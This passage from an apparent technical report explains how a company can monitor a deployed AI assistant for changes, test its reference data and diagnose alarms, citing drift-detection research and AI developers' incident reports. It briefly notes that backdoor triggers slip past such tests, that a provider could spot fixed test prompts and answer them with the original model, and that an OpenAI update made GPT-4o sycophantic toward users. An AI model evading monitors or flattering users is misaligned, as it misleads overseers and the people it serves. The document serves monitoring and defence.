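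The tolerance depends mostly on which variation is treated as harmless, and researchers don't agree on this. Richter and colleagues accept a rise in temperature from 0.7 to 1.2. In their experiments, Karvonen and colleagues treat a rise from 1.0 to 1.1 as a fault, but elsewhere they suggest it as one way to set the limit of acceptable variation. A company could start by listing changes it has already accepted, such as a rewording of the assistant's instructions, and measuring the distance for each. It should also measure the distance for the smallest change it must detect. If these distances overlap, no tolerance will separate the two kinds of change, and the company needs a better measure of behaviour.

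### Changes above the tolerance can also pass

In arguing that detection eventually occurs, Richter and colleagues assume that skilled bets make the wealth grow whenever the distance exceeds $\epsilon$. This holds when $\epsilon$ is zero, but not always when $\epsilon$ is positive. Each bet multiplies the wealth by a factor, so long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of these factors, which is lower than the logarithm of their average.

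Suppose the live assistant's failure rate has doubled from 4% to 8%, and the company compares it with the approved copy using only the grades "acceptable" and "failed". If the two versions fail independently, the best possible bets increase the wealth by about 0.7% a prompt when there is no tolerance. By the definition above, the distance can be almost 0.04, and a rise of one percentage point would be a distance of almost 0.01. But with a tolerance of 0.01, the wealth shrinks by about 0.3% a prompt, so the alarm will probably never come even though the change is four times the tolerance.

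Richter and colleagues use smaller tolerances than this definition implies, because they estimate distances with the same kind of network that places the bets. Under the best bets, the estimate for a one-point rise would be about 0.0012, and a test with that tolerance would detect the doubling after about 500 prompts. But 0.0012 is well below the defined distance, so the false alarm guarantee would no longer cover a one-point rise. The estimates also depend on how much data the network learns from. For two of the altered Llama versions, they were still rising even with the entire dataset. A published tolerance therefore effectively changes when a company uses it with a different network or sample size.

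### Exact equality or a tolerance

A customer who pays for a particular model may reasonably object to any undisclosed change. Safety is another reason to require exact equality with the reference, because a small difference on the test prompts may accompany a large difference on other prompts. Gao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment supports this. An auditor who used only Wikipedia prompts would have found a modest change in style, and might have accepted it if the test allowed small differences, even though the model had been fine-tuned on code.

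A comparison should tolerate small differences because two systems' output distributions are rarely identical, even when both run the stated model. Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on two types of graphics processor. The MMD test, set to a 5% false alarm rate, detected a difference in about 14% of trials for Llama and Mistral and 8% for Gemma. Hardware probably explains some of the excess over 5%.

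Tests of exact equality also tend to include a tolerance, even if it isn't called one. For example, a test may list both 16-bit and 32-bit parameters as acceptable. Gao and colleagues repeated each test ten times and flagged an endpoint only if at least half of the repeats found a difference, and Zhu and colleagues looked for a difference in more than half of their trials. Such a rule allows small changes, but how small depends on the number of samples, not on harm. A list of acceptable setups makes the choice of what to tolerate explicit, though it will flag a harmless setup that nobody thought to include.

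Newer methods make exact tests cheaper and more sensitive. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts at which the model's two most probable first tokens are tied. If a change to the model separates their logits by $d$, the probability of the favoured token becomes

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

With $d = 0.02$ and a temperature of 1, this probability is 50.5%, which is almost impossible to distinguish from a tie. At a temperature of 0.01 it is 88%, and a few dozen answers are enough to detect the change. To find such prompts, the auditor sends each of a set of random inputs three times at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce different answers. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues tested. The method doesn't require access to the model's parameters or probabilities, and they report that it costs a thirtieth as much as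 other methods that use only text.

The method is designed to detect changes of any origin or size, including a switch to different hardware, so alarms could be frequent. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints over more than four months. The checks identified 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Two of the providers declined to give details, and one of them said that it makes changes regularly. The checks compared each day's probabilities with the previous day's, so they may have missed gradual changes, as can happen with any rolling reference.

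The company can use both kinds of test if it attaches different consequences to them. When a cheap exact test detects a change, the company could question the supplier and run a new round of grading. Only a change in graded behaviour beyond the tolerance would justify withdrawing the assistant. Responding to the exact test's alarms would then cost little, and the company wouldn't have to treat every change as harmful.

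### Rare behaviours, changing graders and unrepresentative prompts

Comparing distributions is a poor way to find rare behaviour. If an update makes the assistant give dangerous advice on one prompt in 10,000, a random sample of 400 prompts has only a 4% chance of including any such prompt. Richter and colleagues say that their test isn't designed for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. If the trigger never occurs in the prompts, more samples won't help, and someone would have to search for the trigger.

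A grader update can also distort a comparison between new scores and stored ones. Richter and colleagues' design largely avoids this, because the same grader scores both models' answers to each prompt. A company that can no longer run the approved model should keep that model's answers as well as their scores, so that the current grader can rescore the answers.

A shared grader still limits what the test can detect. When Richter and colleagues added random noise to the toxicity scores, the test needed more prompts to reach the same detection rate. A grader that gives the same score to good and bad answers is a more serious problem, because no number of prompts will reveal the difference. Richter and colleagues note that designing a measure for behaviours such as deception is an open problem.

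The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of statistic. Zhu and colleagues' test scored 0.39 against the 4-bit version of Gemma on ordinary conversations but only 0.14 on programming tasks. A company whose customers ask about invoices therefore can't assume that results from Wikipedia extracts apply to those questions. Fixed prompts also allow a dishonest provider to recognise the test and answer it with the original model, so Zhu and colleagues use prompts that resemble normal traffic and send each one only once. If the company samples prompts from the assistant's recent use, the test is harder to recognise and better matches real use, but the company must then send the same prompts to both models, as in the earlier comparison of failure rates.

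## Testing a reference before relying on it

A company can find many errors in a reference before the monitor goes live. Suppose it has set the assistant's reference from a month of grades (12,000 responses) and has then graded 400 responses a day for another 90 days. It needs the later grades to test the reference because a reference always fits the data it came from, whether or not it fits new data.

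### Splitting the reference sample

The quickest check compares the reference sample with itself. The company shuffles the 12,000 responses, splits them in half, and runs its usual comparison, treating one half as the reference and the other as new data. The halves differ only by chance, so a test at the 5% level should find a difference in about 5% of splits.

Microsoft's *p-Values for Your p-Values* describes how engineers there use this check on online experiments, where it is called an A/A test. They randomly split logged users 100 times or more, calculate a p-value for each metric every time, and test whether the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For one healthy metric, 9 of 200 p-values fell below 0.05, close to the expected 10. For another, all 200 were near 0.32 because a logging error had given one user over a million clicks. If that user has $M$ clicks and each group has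 $n$ users, the difference between the group averages is about $M/n$, and so is its estimated standard error. Every split therefore gives a difference about one standard error from zero, which corresponds to a p-value near 0.32. One response stuck in a loop could dominate the assistant's average response length in the same way and hide a real change.

Metrics that count rare events also fail the check. Microsoft measured one action that only 15 users performed. There are only eight ways to divide 15 people into two groups by size, from 15 and 0 to 8 and 7, so the 200 splits produced only eight different p-values. The assistant's severe failures, at one in 1,000 responses, would number about 12 in the month and have the same problem. Across about a dozen Microsoft products, 10–15% of metrics typically failed, which suggests that the check is worth the small effort even for a team that trusts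 its software.

These are faults in the detector. A random split can't reveal a wrong reference, because both halves contain the same error. If the month had too many easy requests, each half has too many. Passing the test also doesn't show that the detector can detect real changes. In Singh's simulations, MMD raised hardly any false alarms but detected almost none of the real changes.

The company should split the data in half by whatever might make responses similar, such as the day they were produced. Suppose the true failure rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Randomly assigning individual responses to the halves hides this variation, because each half gets responses from every day. If the company randomly assigns whole days instead, a test that assumes independent responses finds a difference at the 5% level in about 17% of splits.

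One way to test whether the process was stable is to compare the first 15 days with the last 15. With 6,000 responses in each half, the comparison has about an 80% chance of detecting a change of one percentage point. It would easily detect the faulty prompt template that raised the failure rate from 4% to 6% halfway through the month, even if no single day crossed the control limit, because the halves would differ by about five standard errors. It would miss a fault that affected both halves equally, such as one that lasted all month or only the middle ten days.

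Trying every possible split point would find the second of these. *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2020) uses a method that compares the data before and after each point and keeps the largest difference. As with any repeated testing, the threshold has to be higher than for a single comparison. In the paper, running 81 tests at the 5% level on a growing sample of unchanged data produced at least one false alarm in 23% of simulations.

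Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, checked monitors for AI models that read chest X-rays. They first compared random samples within the reference, then compared the reference with unaltered images from the separate set they would monitor. The second comparison is more informative because it could have exposed a reference that didn't fit the monitored set. In both checks, each monitor raised one or two alarms in 30 comparisons, about what a test with a 5% false-alarm rate should give. But two alarms in 30 are compatible with any true rate from 0.8% to 22%, so 30 comparisons are too few to confirm the 5% rate.

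### Back-tests expose only references that are too strict

In a back-test, the company runs the monitor over past days that it judges normal on other evidence and counts the alarms. With the correct 4% reference, 90 normal days should produce 0.3 alarms on average. The chance of two or more is only about 4%, so two alarms are a reason to investigate the reference, and three or more (a 0.4% chance) are a reason to reject it.

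A 3% reference would produce about five alarms in the same 90 days, with a 96% chance of at least two, so the company would almost certainly find the error. The healthy assistant would almost never reach the limit set by a 6% reference, so the back-test would produce no alarms and look perfect.

No alarms in 90 days is very weak evidence that a reference is wrong, because a correct reference also gives that result 74% of the time. A company that believes its 6% reference expects a false alarm every 456 days. It would need about 1,365 normal days, or nearly four years, without an alarm before that result was surprising at the 5% level. A back-test that counts alarms is therefore good at finding references that waste staff time with false alarms, but almost useless for finding those that miss a doubled failure rate.

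Banks have faced this problem with their risk models. Each day, a bank with an approved model estimates its value-at-risk, a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days. It counts the days on which it lost more, which are called exceptions. Under the Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), up to four exceptions in 250 trading days put the model in a green zone, which raises no concern. Five to nine put it in a yellow zone, where the supervisor may ask questions and raise the bank's capital requirement, and ten or more put it in a red zone. The Committee rejected a single threshold because none makes it unlikely both that supervisors reject an accurate model and that they accept an inaccurate one. If they rejected models at seven exceptions, for example, they would still have a 37.5% chance of accepting a model whose estimate is exceeded on 3% of days.

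The green zone has no minimum number of exceptions, and many banks' estimates turned out to be far too cautious. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, studied the six largest Canadian commercial banks and estimated that they had overstated their risk by 19% to 79%. The banks had two exceptions in 7,354 trading days, when accurate models would have produced about 74. With so few exceptions, each bank would have been in the green zone every year.

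A supervisor has some reason to tolerate this, since a bank that overstates its risk holds more capital than it needs. The company has no such reason, because a limit that is too high leaves its customers with more bad answers. Incentives may also contribute to overstated risk. *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"* (Manganelli, 2001) lists the supervisor's asymmetric penalties among the causes of overcautious estimates. I would expect a monitoring team to set its limits too high for a similar reason if it has to explain every false alarm but never hears about the deviations it missed.

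Counting unusually good days as well removes part of the asymmetry. With the 6% reference, the healthy assistant would fall below the lower limit on three or four of the 90 days. If the reference were correct, the company would expect such a day about once in nine years, so even one should make it suspicious. But this check catches only large errors in the reference. With a 5% reference, the lower limit is 6.9 failures, and there is a 73% chance that none of the 90 days falls below it. Yet with that reference, the company would detect a doubling of the failure rate to 8% on only 38% of days.

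### Which days count as normal

Evidence that a period was normal has to come from outside the monitor. Suppose the 3% reference raises five alarms, and staff remove those five days because they decide the days must have been abnormal. The reference then passes the test. Staff can also make the opposite mistake and include a fault that nobody noticed. If a broken tool kept the failure rate at 6% for all 90 days, the 6% reference would fit those days perfectly.

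Better evidence includes the supplier's release notes, outage logs, complaint counts, and a few hundred transcripts that people reread without knowing what the monitor found. None of these is conclusive. A month with few complaints may only mean that few customers bothered to complain, so it's best to require several sources to agree. It's also best to choose the period before running the back-test.

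The data must also measure what the monitor will measure. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that a large share of US and international banks tested their models on profits that included fees and commissions, which the value-at-risk estimate doesn't cover. Fee income offsets trading losses, so losses exceed the estimate on fewer days, which they show can lead banks to accept misspecified models. Automated test messages that the assistant always handles correctly might cause the same problem. If responses to these messages made up a quarter of the graded responses, a 4% failure rate among the rest would appear as 3% overall, and the 3% reference would pass.

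### Comparing the whole distribution

Comparing the average failure rate with the reference takes far less data than counting alarms, because it uses every response instead of only the few most extreme days. It can also show that the reference is too high or too low. In five normal days, the assistant fails on about 80 of 2,000 responses. With a 6% reference, the expected number is 120, with a standard error of 10.6, so the result is almost four standard errors too low. If the reference were correct, a result that low would occur less than once in 10,000 times.

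Smaller errors take longer to detect. The company needs about a month of normal days to have an 80% chance of finding that the reference is half a percentage point too high, and about four months to have the same chance if it is a quarter of a point too high. Variation between days would lengthen both periods.

The average can be right while the spread is wrong, so the company should compare the rest of the distribution too. The standard tool is the probability integral transform. Let $F_0(x)$ be the probability, under the reference, of a result no higher than $x$. The company replaces each day's result with

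$$u = F_0(x)$$

which is the day's position in the reference distribution. If the reference is right, a tenth of normal days fall in its lowest tenth, another tenth in the next, and so on, so the values of $u$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The p-value of a test for unusually high results is $1-u$, so p-values should be spread evenly as well. A company whose monitoring software reports only p-values can therefore run the same check on them.

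Counts need an adjustment, because many days have exactly the same number of failures and $u$ can take only certain values. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) gives the usual solution, which is to draw $u$ at random from the interval that belongs to the count:

$$u = F_0(x-1) + v\,[F_0(x) - F_0(x-1)]$$

where $v$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Under the 4% reference, a day with 19 failures gets a value between 0.75 and 0.82. Under the 6% reference, the same day gets a value between 0.12 and 0.17. *Demand Forecasting of Individual Probability Density Functions with Machine Learning* (2020) uses this method for daily sales. Another version, which *Spatio-temporal modeling for record-breaking temperature events in Spain* (2024) takes from Czado and co-authors, spreads each observation evenly over its interval, so the result doesn't depend on a random draw.

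The company then plots the 90 values as a histogram with ten bars. If the values pile up at one end, the centre of the reference is wrong. A pile at the low end means normal results are lower than the reference predicts. If the values pile up at both ends, the reference is too narrow, so too many days look extreme. If they gather in the middle, the reference is too wide.

The next table compares this check with the back-test over 90 normal days at a true rate of 4%. Each tenth should contain nine days.

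| Reference | Alarms in the back-test | Days in the lowest tenth | Days in the highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.9 | 1 | 39 |
| 4% | 0.3 | 9 | 9 |
| 5% | almost none | 33 | 1 |
| 6% | almost none | 63 | almost none |

The 5% and 6% references, which the back-test can't tell from a correct one, are obviously wrong here.

A correct reference won't give a flat histogram. *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry* (2022) uses the Poisson distribution to work out how uneven the bars may be by chance. If the bars average nine days each, the 95% range for a bar is 4 to 15 days. More than a quarter of correct references will have at least one of their ten bars outside that range, so one such bar in the middle of the histogram is weak evidence that the reference is wrong.

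Errors in the spread are harder to find than errors in the centre. Variation between days with a standard deviation of one percentage point puts about 17 of the 90 days in each of the outer tenths instead of the expected 9, which is noticeable. But if the company has underestimated the standard deviation of a normally distributed measure by 10%, it needs about 390 days of data for an 80% chance of detecting the error, even though the error more than doubles the rate of false alarms.

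A flat histogram also doesn't prove that a reference is useful. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) points out that overly diffuse, uninformative distributions can pass this check. Suppose the assistant fails 4% of the time for ten months and 6% in the two holiday months, and the company pools all twelve months into one reference. The histogram will be flat over a full year, but to keep false alarms as rare as before, the company has to set the alarm at 35 failures. On ordinary days, the monitor then catches a doubling to 8% only 32% of the time.

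### Checking for dependence between days

When a reference is right, one day's $u$ also gives no information about the next day's. The pooled reference fails this check because nearly all its highest values come from the same two months. To test for this kind of dependence, *Neural Lévy SDE for State-Dependent Risk and Density Forecasting* (2025), which forecasts financial prices, plots the histogram and also calculates the correlation between values up to 20 steps apart.

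With 90 days of data, the correlation between consecutive values has a standard error of about 0.11 if the days are independent, so a correlation above 0.2 deserves attention. If the true failure rate varies by one percentage point and its values on consecutive days have a correlation of 0.8, the daily counts have a correlation of about 0.41, which is nearly four standard errors from zero. With 30 days, it would be just over two standard errors from zero. The company should also compare days a week apart, since weekend users may ask different questions.

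The Berkowitz test combines several of these checks. It converts each $u$ to the corresponding quantile of a standard normal distribution, then tests whether the results have a mean of zero, a variance of one and no correlation from one day to the next. If the reference fails, the company still has to look at the histogram and the correlations to learn which of the three is wrong.

Dependence between days also affects the back-test. The 4% probability of two alarms in 90 days was calculated assuming that days are independent, and the Basle Committee's framework makes the same assumption. If bad days come in runs, a correct reference will give two alarms in 90 days more than 4% of the time.

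### Seeding known deviations

None of the checks so far measures how often the monitor would catch a real fault. To find out, the company can insert outputs with a known fault into normal data and count the alarms. To simulate a doubling of the failure rate, it copies past normal days and gives each response a 4.2% chance of being replaced by a known failure. The number of replacements should vary from day to day, because replacing exactly 17 responses every day would remove some of the ordinary variation, and the correct monitor would then catch about 90% of the days with inserted failures instead of 79%.

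Unlike the back-test, the seeded test exposes references that are too loose but misses those that are too strict. The correct reference raises an alarm on about 80% of seeded days and the 6% reference on about 12%, while the 3% reference raises one on nearly all of them. A company that runs both checks can find errors in either direction, but one that runs only the seeded test will tend to choose references that are too strict.

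Ten seeded days, which require about 170 faulty responses, are enough to distinguish the correct reference from the 6% reference. With the correct reference, the monitor has a 99% chance of raising an alarm on at least five of the ten days, compared with 0.3% with the 6% reference. Estimating the detection rate precisely requires more seeded days. If the monitor catches 16 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the rate still runs from 56% to 94%.

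The company can run this test without knowing the true normal rate, because the seeded failures are added to whatever the assistant really does. If the 6% reference is right, the monitor should catch 57% of seeded days. If it catches only 12%, either the reference or the grading must be wrong.

Seeded responses should go through the grader with the others. If the company marks them as failures itself, the test checks only the control limit. If the grader misses 30% of the seeded failures, the monitor raises an alarm on about 45% of days, even with the correct reference.

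The test should also include faults that arrive gradually or disappear again, as well as a sudden, permanent doubling. Ackerman and colleagues trained a classifier on nine of the ten handwritten digits and used the tenth as the fault. Each run began with 50 batches of familiar digits, so any alarm during those batches was false. The unfamiliar digit then appeared suddenly, appeared gradually over many batches, or disappeared again after 15. They repeated this 50 times for each digit and recorded both the false alarms and the delay before detection. The same design would suit the assistant, with a stretch of normal days before each seeded fault.

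### Do seeded faults resemble real ones?

How well a monitor detects seeded faults may be a poor predictor of how well it detects others. Badea and colleagues altered X-ray images in 30 ways, including blur, noise and changes in brightness. A monitor of the model's internal representation raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a monitor of its outputs did so in 52%. The researchers describe the alterations as a stress test and don't claim that each one reproduces a specific fault in a hospital.

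They also made six changes to the representation that couldn't affect the model's outputs. The first monitor detected all six and the second detected none. A high detection rate can therefore include alarms about harmless changes. The company should also introduce harmless changes, such as a new greeting, and separately count the alarms they trigger.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested monitors on both a real change, the arrival of COVID-19, and seeded changes, using 239,235 hospital chest X-rays. The researchers seeded each change by replacing part of a sample with images from one kind of patient. Replacing 5% of 4,000 images was enough for detection when the new patients were aged 18 to 35, but it took 30% when they were over 65, and the researchers couldn't explain why. A company that had seeded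 only the first change would have greatly overestimated its monitor's sensitivity.

Sample size was just as important. Increasing the share of men never produced a p-value below 0.1 with samples of 500 images. With samples of 4,000, the p-value fell below 0.05 only after a 40% increase. Yet samples of 500 were enough to detect the first wave of COVID-19, with some delay. The pandemic changed both the images and the mix of patients, so it was probably easier to detect than a change in one characteristic. Seeded faults can therefore make a monitor look worse than it is, as well as better.

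Evidence from monitors in routine use is scarcer. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* found only a small number of recent reports on clinical monitoring systems in operation. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, used to predict which chronic patients would need hospital care. Its monitor detected a real change in one of the model's 48 inputs. The paper says the change could have affected patients' risk scores if that input had been more important to the model. This shows that such a monitor can work, but one success is not enough to estimate how often it would detect a real change.

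A company's own past faults are usually the most realistic ones it can use to test a monitor. When it removes an outage from the reference sample, it should keep the responses from those days and use them later as seeded deviations. If the assistant's search tool breaks again, the failures will probably look much like the last ones. The company still has to invent faults that have never happened, and the monitor's detection rate on those will be a rougher guide to how well it would catch real ones.

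## Telling a changed system from a wrong reference after an alarm

An alarm shows that the results and the reference disagree, but not whether the system changed or the reference was wrong. Suppose the assistant has 32 failures in a day's 400 responses. The company would expect that count if the failure rate had just doubled to 8%, or if it had been 8% all along. The count is equally probable in both cases, so no statistic calculated from it can distinguish them.

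Months without alarms point to a recent change, because if the normal rate had always been 8%, a chart with a 4% reference would have raised an alarm on 79% of days from the start. But they don't show whether the model, the requests or the grader changed. If only the requests changed, the model is as good as before and the reference is out of date. To find out which one changed, the company needs evidence from outside the monitor.

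Many organisations seem to struggle after an alarm. Naveed and colleagues sorted the reported difficulties of monitoring into 19 kinds. The most common was finding the root cause of a problem, mentioned in 31 of their 94 sources. They also found that investigation still depends heavily on people. A participant in a workshop for Rao and colleagues' report said the plan after detecting an anomaly was unclear.

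### Harder requests or a worse model

Suppose easy requests fail 2% of the time and hard ones 12%, and 80% of requests are normally easy. The overall failure rate is then 4%. If the share of easy requests drops to 40%, the rate rises to 8% with no change in the model. The table compares this with an update that doubles the failure rate on both kinds of request.

| | Easy requests | Hard requests | Expected failures |
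|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 320, of which 6.4 fail | 80, of which 9.6 fail | 16 |
| More hard requests, same model | 160, of which 3.2 fail | 240, of which 28.8 fail | 32 |
| Same requests, worse model | 320, of which 12.8 fail | 80, of which 19.2 fail | 32 |

The monitor sees 32 failures in both of the last two rows. To tell them apart, the company calculates what today's failure rate would have been with the old prompt mix. If $w_k$ is the share of requests of type $k$ in the reference period, and $r_k$ is today's failure rate for that type, the reweighted rate is

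$$\sum_k w_k r_k$$

With more hard requests and the same model, this is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%, so the prompt mix explains the whole rise. With the worse model, it is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 24% = 8%, so the mix explains none of it.

For the shift to 40% easy requests, the reweighted rate has a standard error of about one percentage point, the same as an ordinary day's rate. The reweighted rate becomes much less precise if one type of request nearly disappears. If only 5% of today's requests are easy, 20 responses have to represent the easy requests that made up 80% of the old mix. The standard error rises to 2.5 points, and one day's data can't reliably distinguish a rate of 4% from one of 8%. The company could fix this by grading more responses to easy requests.

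Often both things change at once. If $v_k$ is today's share of type $k$ and $p_k$ its old failure rate, the rise in the overall rate is

$$\sum_k (v_k - w_k)\,p_k \;+\; \sum_k v_k\,(r_k - p_k)$$

The first sum is the effect of the new mix and the second is the effect of changed behaviour. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) points out that econometricians use the same kind of split, called the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to explain disparities.

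The split depends on which mix of requests is used to measure the model's effect. Suppose 40% of requests are now easy, and an update has raised the failure rates to 3% and 14%. The overall rate has risen 5.6 points to 9.6%. The formula attributes 4.0 points to the mix and 1.6 to the model, but on the old mix, the same update would have raised the rate by only 1.2 points. The two changes reinforce each other because the model got worse mainly on the requests that became more common. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) also warns that changes in inputs and changes in the relationship a model has learned can compound each other. A company that reports such a split should say which mix it used.

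### Why the alarm may still matter

A reweighted failure rate of 4% means the model didn't cause the increase, but 8% of the answers customers receive are still failures. Whether more customers are getting bad answers depends on why the mix of requests changed. Suppose the assistant normally handles 8,000 easy and 2,000 hard requests a day, with 400 failures. If a new help page answers most of the easy questions and only 1,333 still reach the assistant, the failure rate doubles to 8%, but the number of failures drops to about 267. If hard requests instead rise to 12,000, the failure rate is also 8%, but the assistant fails 1,600 times a day. In the first case, the company can probably leave the assistant alone. In the second, it may need to send hard requests to its staff, even though the model works as well as it did when the company approved it.

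### Changes that reweighting hides

Reweighting treats all requests of one type alike, so it can hide changes within a type. Suppose half of the hard requests are about refunds and fail 6% of the time, and half are about technical faults and fail 18% of the time. If an update swaps these two rates, hard requests still fail 12% of the time and the reweighted rate stays at 4%, although customers who want refunds now get three times as many bad answers. Reweighting can also make an unchanged model look slightly worse. If technical faults grow to three-quarters of hard requests, the failure rate for hard requests rises to 15% and the reweighted rate to 4.6%.

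Finer categories reduce both errors but leave fewer responses in each category. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. Despite the similar averages, the model may be much less accurate for some group of patients. The paper's method first tests whether the model's performance has fallen by more than a chosen tolerance for any group above a chosen size. If it has, the method tests whether a change in a few variables could explain the decline. It can only search for groups that the recorded variables describe, so a company that doesn't record whether a request concerns a refund could still miss the problem.

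New kinds of request drop out of the calculation entirely. If a tenth of today's requests are about a product that didn't exist in the reference period, their old share is zero, so the reweighted rate ignores them even if every answer is wrong. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by dividing a drop in performance into three parts:

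- more of the hard inputs that were already common,
- changed results on inputs common to both periods, and
- poor results on inputs that used to be rare or absent.

Their method also works for inputs without clear categories. It trains a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, and gives the most weight to those that the classifier can't confidently assign to either period. The company would compare the model's results on the kinds of requests that appear in both periods, and see its results on unfamiliar requests separately.

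### Keeping one part fixed

Other checks keep one part of the system fixed and see whether the failure rate still rises. They don't depend on sorting requests correctly.

**Replaying old prompts.** The company stores 1,000 prompts from the reference period and sends them to the live assistant after an alarm. Because the prompts are unchanged, a higher failure rate can't come from the prompt mix. With 1,000 prompts, a doubling of the failure rate from 4% to 8% is a difference of about 3.8 standard errors, compared with 2.4 for 400 prompts. Staff should keep the stored prompts out of development, as with any held-out data.

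Replaying single prompts also misses faults that depend on what came before the prompt. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one from March 2026 in Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once. Instead, it did so again at every later turn, so the model seemed forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's staff all missed the bug, and finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. To trigger the bug in a replay, the company would need to replay whole conversations, including the pauses.

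A copy of the approved version can answer today's prompts alongside the current version. If both fail 8% of the time, the update isn't the cause.

To check whether the grader has changed, the company can have the current grader mark stored responses again and compare the new verdicts with the old ones. Suppose an update makes the grader fail 4% of good responses. The assistant's apparent failure rate then rises from 4% to 7.8%, although its answers are as good as before. Regrading 1,000 stored responses would turn about 38 passes into failures. An inconsistent grader will also change some verdicts by chance, but those changes should go in both directions.

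The next table shows what these checks would find, on average, if a single cause had doubled the measured failure rate. All figures come from the current grader.

| Cause | Current version on old prompts | Approved version on today's prompts | Old responses, regraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder requests | 4% | 8% | 4% |
| A worse model | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| A broken tool that both versions use | 8% | 8% | 4% |
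| A stricter grader | 8% | 8% | 8% |

Each of the four causes gives a different pattern, but no single check separates them all. A new version can still be mistaken for a worse model if it writes in a style that the grader wrongly marks down. The results will then match the second row, because the grader still scores the old responses as it did before. Only people who read the new responses can find this error.

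### An order for the checks

The company should start with cheap checks that could make the others unnecessary.

1. **Rule out chance.** Grade another 400 responses from the same day. A second count of 28 or more would be very unlikely if the true rate that day was still 4%.
2. **Check the grader.** Regrade stored responses, which requires no new answers from the assistant. If the verdicts have shifted, every later check that uses the grader is unreliable until someone corrects it.
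3. **Check the requests.** Reweight today's results to the old mix, and look separately at new kinds of request.
4. **Check the system.** Replay old prompts and run the approved version on today's prompts. If the current version does worse, compare the date of the alarm with the record of updates to the model, its instructions and its tools.
5. **Ask people to read the responses.** They should do this if the earlier results conflict, or if the grader may be misjudging a new style.

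If the monitor is new, the company should also grade stored responses from the weeks before the alarm. A failure rate of 8% in those weeks would suggest the reference was wrong from the start.

If the failures are serious and the company can easily go back to the approved version, it should do so before diagnosing the cause. But a recovery after the rollback is weak evidence that the update was at fault, because after a false alarm the next day's count will almost certainly be back within the limit whatever the company does. The company would learn more by returning a random half of the traffic to the old version and comparing the two halves on the same day.

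### Reviewing quiet periods as well as alarms

Investigating alarms shows how many were false but not how many deviations the monitor missed. To estimate both error rates, reviewers also have to judge a random sample of days without an alarm. They shouldn't know which days had an alarm.

Suppose the monitor raised an alarm on 20 days last year. Reviewers judge all 20, along with 40 of the 345 quiet days, and find a real deviation on 12 of the alarm days and two of the quiet days. Two in 40 is 5%, so the monitor probably missed deviations on about 17 of the 345 quiet days. It therefore caught 12 of roughly 29 days with a deviation, or 41%, and raised eight false alarms on about 336 normal days, a rate of 2.4%. Someone who reviewed only the alarms would find that 60% were real and might think the monitor was working fairly well.

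The estimate of missed deviations is rough. The 95% confidence interval for two in 40 is 0.6% to 17%, so the monitor may have missed deviations on anywhere from two to 58 days. Narrowing this range takes a lot of reading, because distinguishing a day at 4% from one at 8% requires several hundred responses. At 400 responses a day, the 60 days would require reading 24,000. The company could save work by reading fewer responses at first and continuing only on days that look doubtful, though it would then overlook some deviations.

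People can also notice problems that no score measures. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* says that before the company released an update to GPT-4o, offline evaluations generally looked good and tests with a small number of users seemed positive, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily), so a better reference for its existing measures might not have revealed the problem.

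### A degradation that Anthropic's evaluations missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the bugs mentioned earlier, which reached users despite the developer's own checks. On 5 August 2025, a routing bug began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. Deployments on 25 and 26 August introduced two more bugs. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could make the software discard the most probable next token.

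On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the routing bug much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some users were affected much more than others, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

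Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first tell their reports apart from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared. On 12 September, Anthropic announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes.

Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. It says its evaluations didn't detect the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. It also says it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three bugs also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to one cause.

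A fault of this size is easy to miss in the assistant's average failure rate. Suppose half of the misrouted responses fail (Anthropic gives no figure for this). With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall failure rate rises from 4% to about 4.4%, and the chart raises an alarm on about one day in 90. Replaying 1,000 old prompts would produce about four extra failures, which is well within chance variation.

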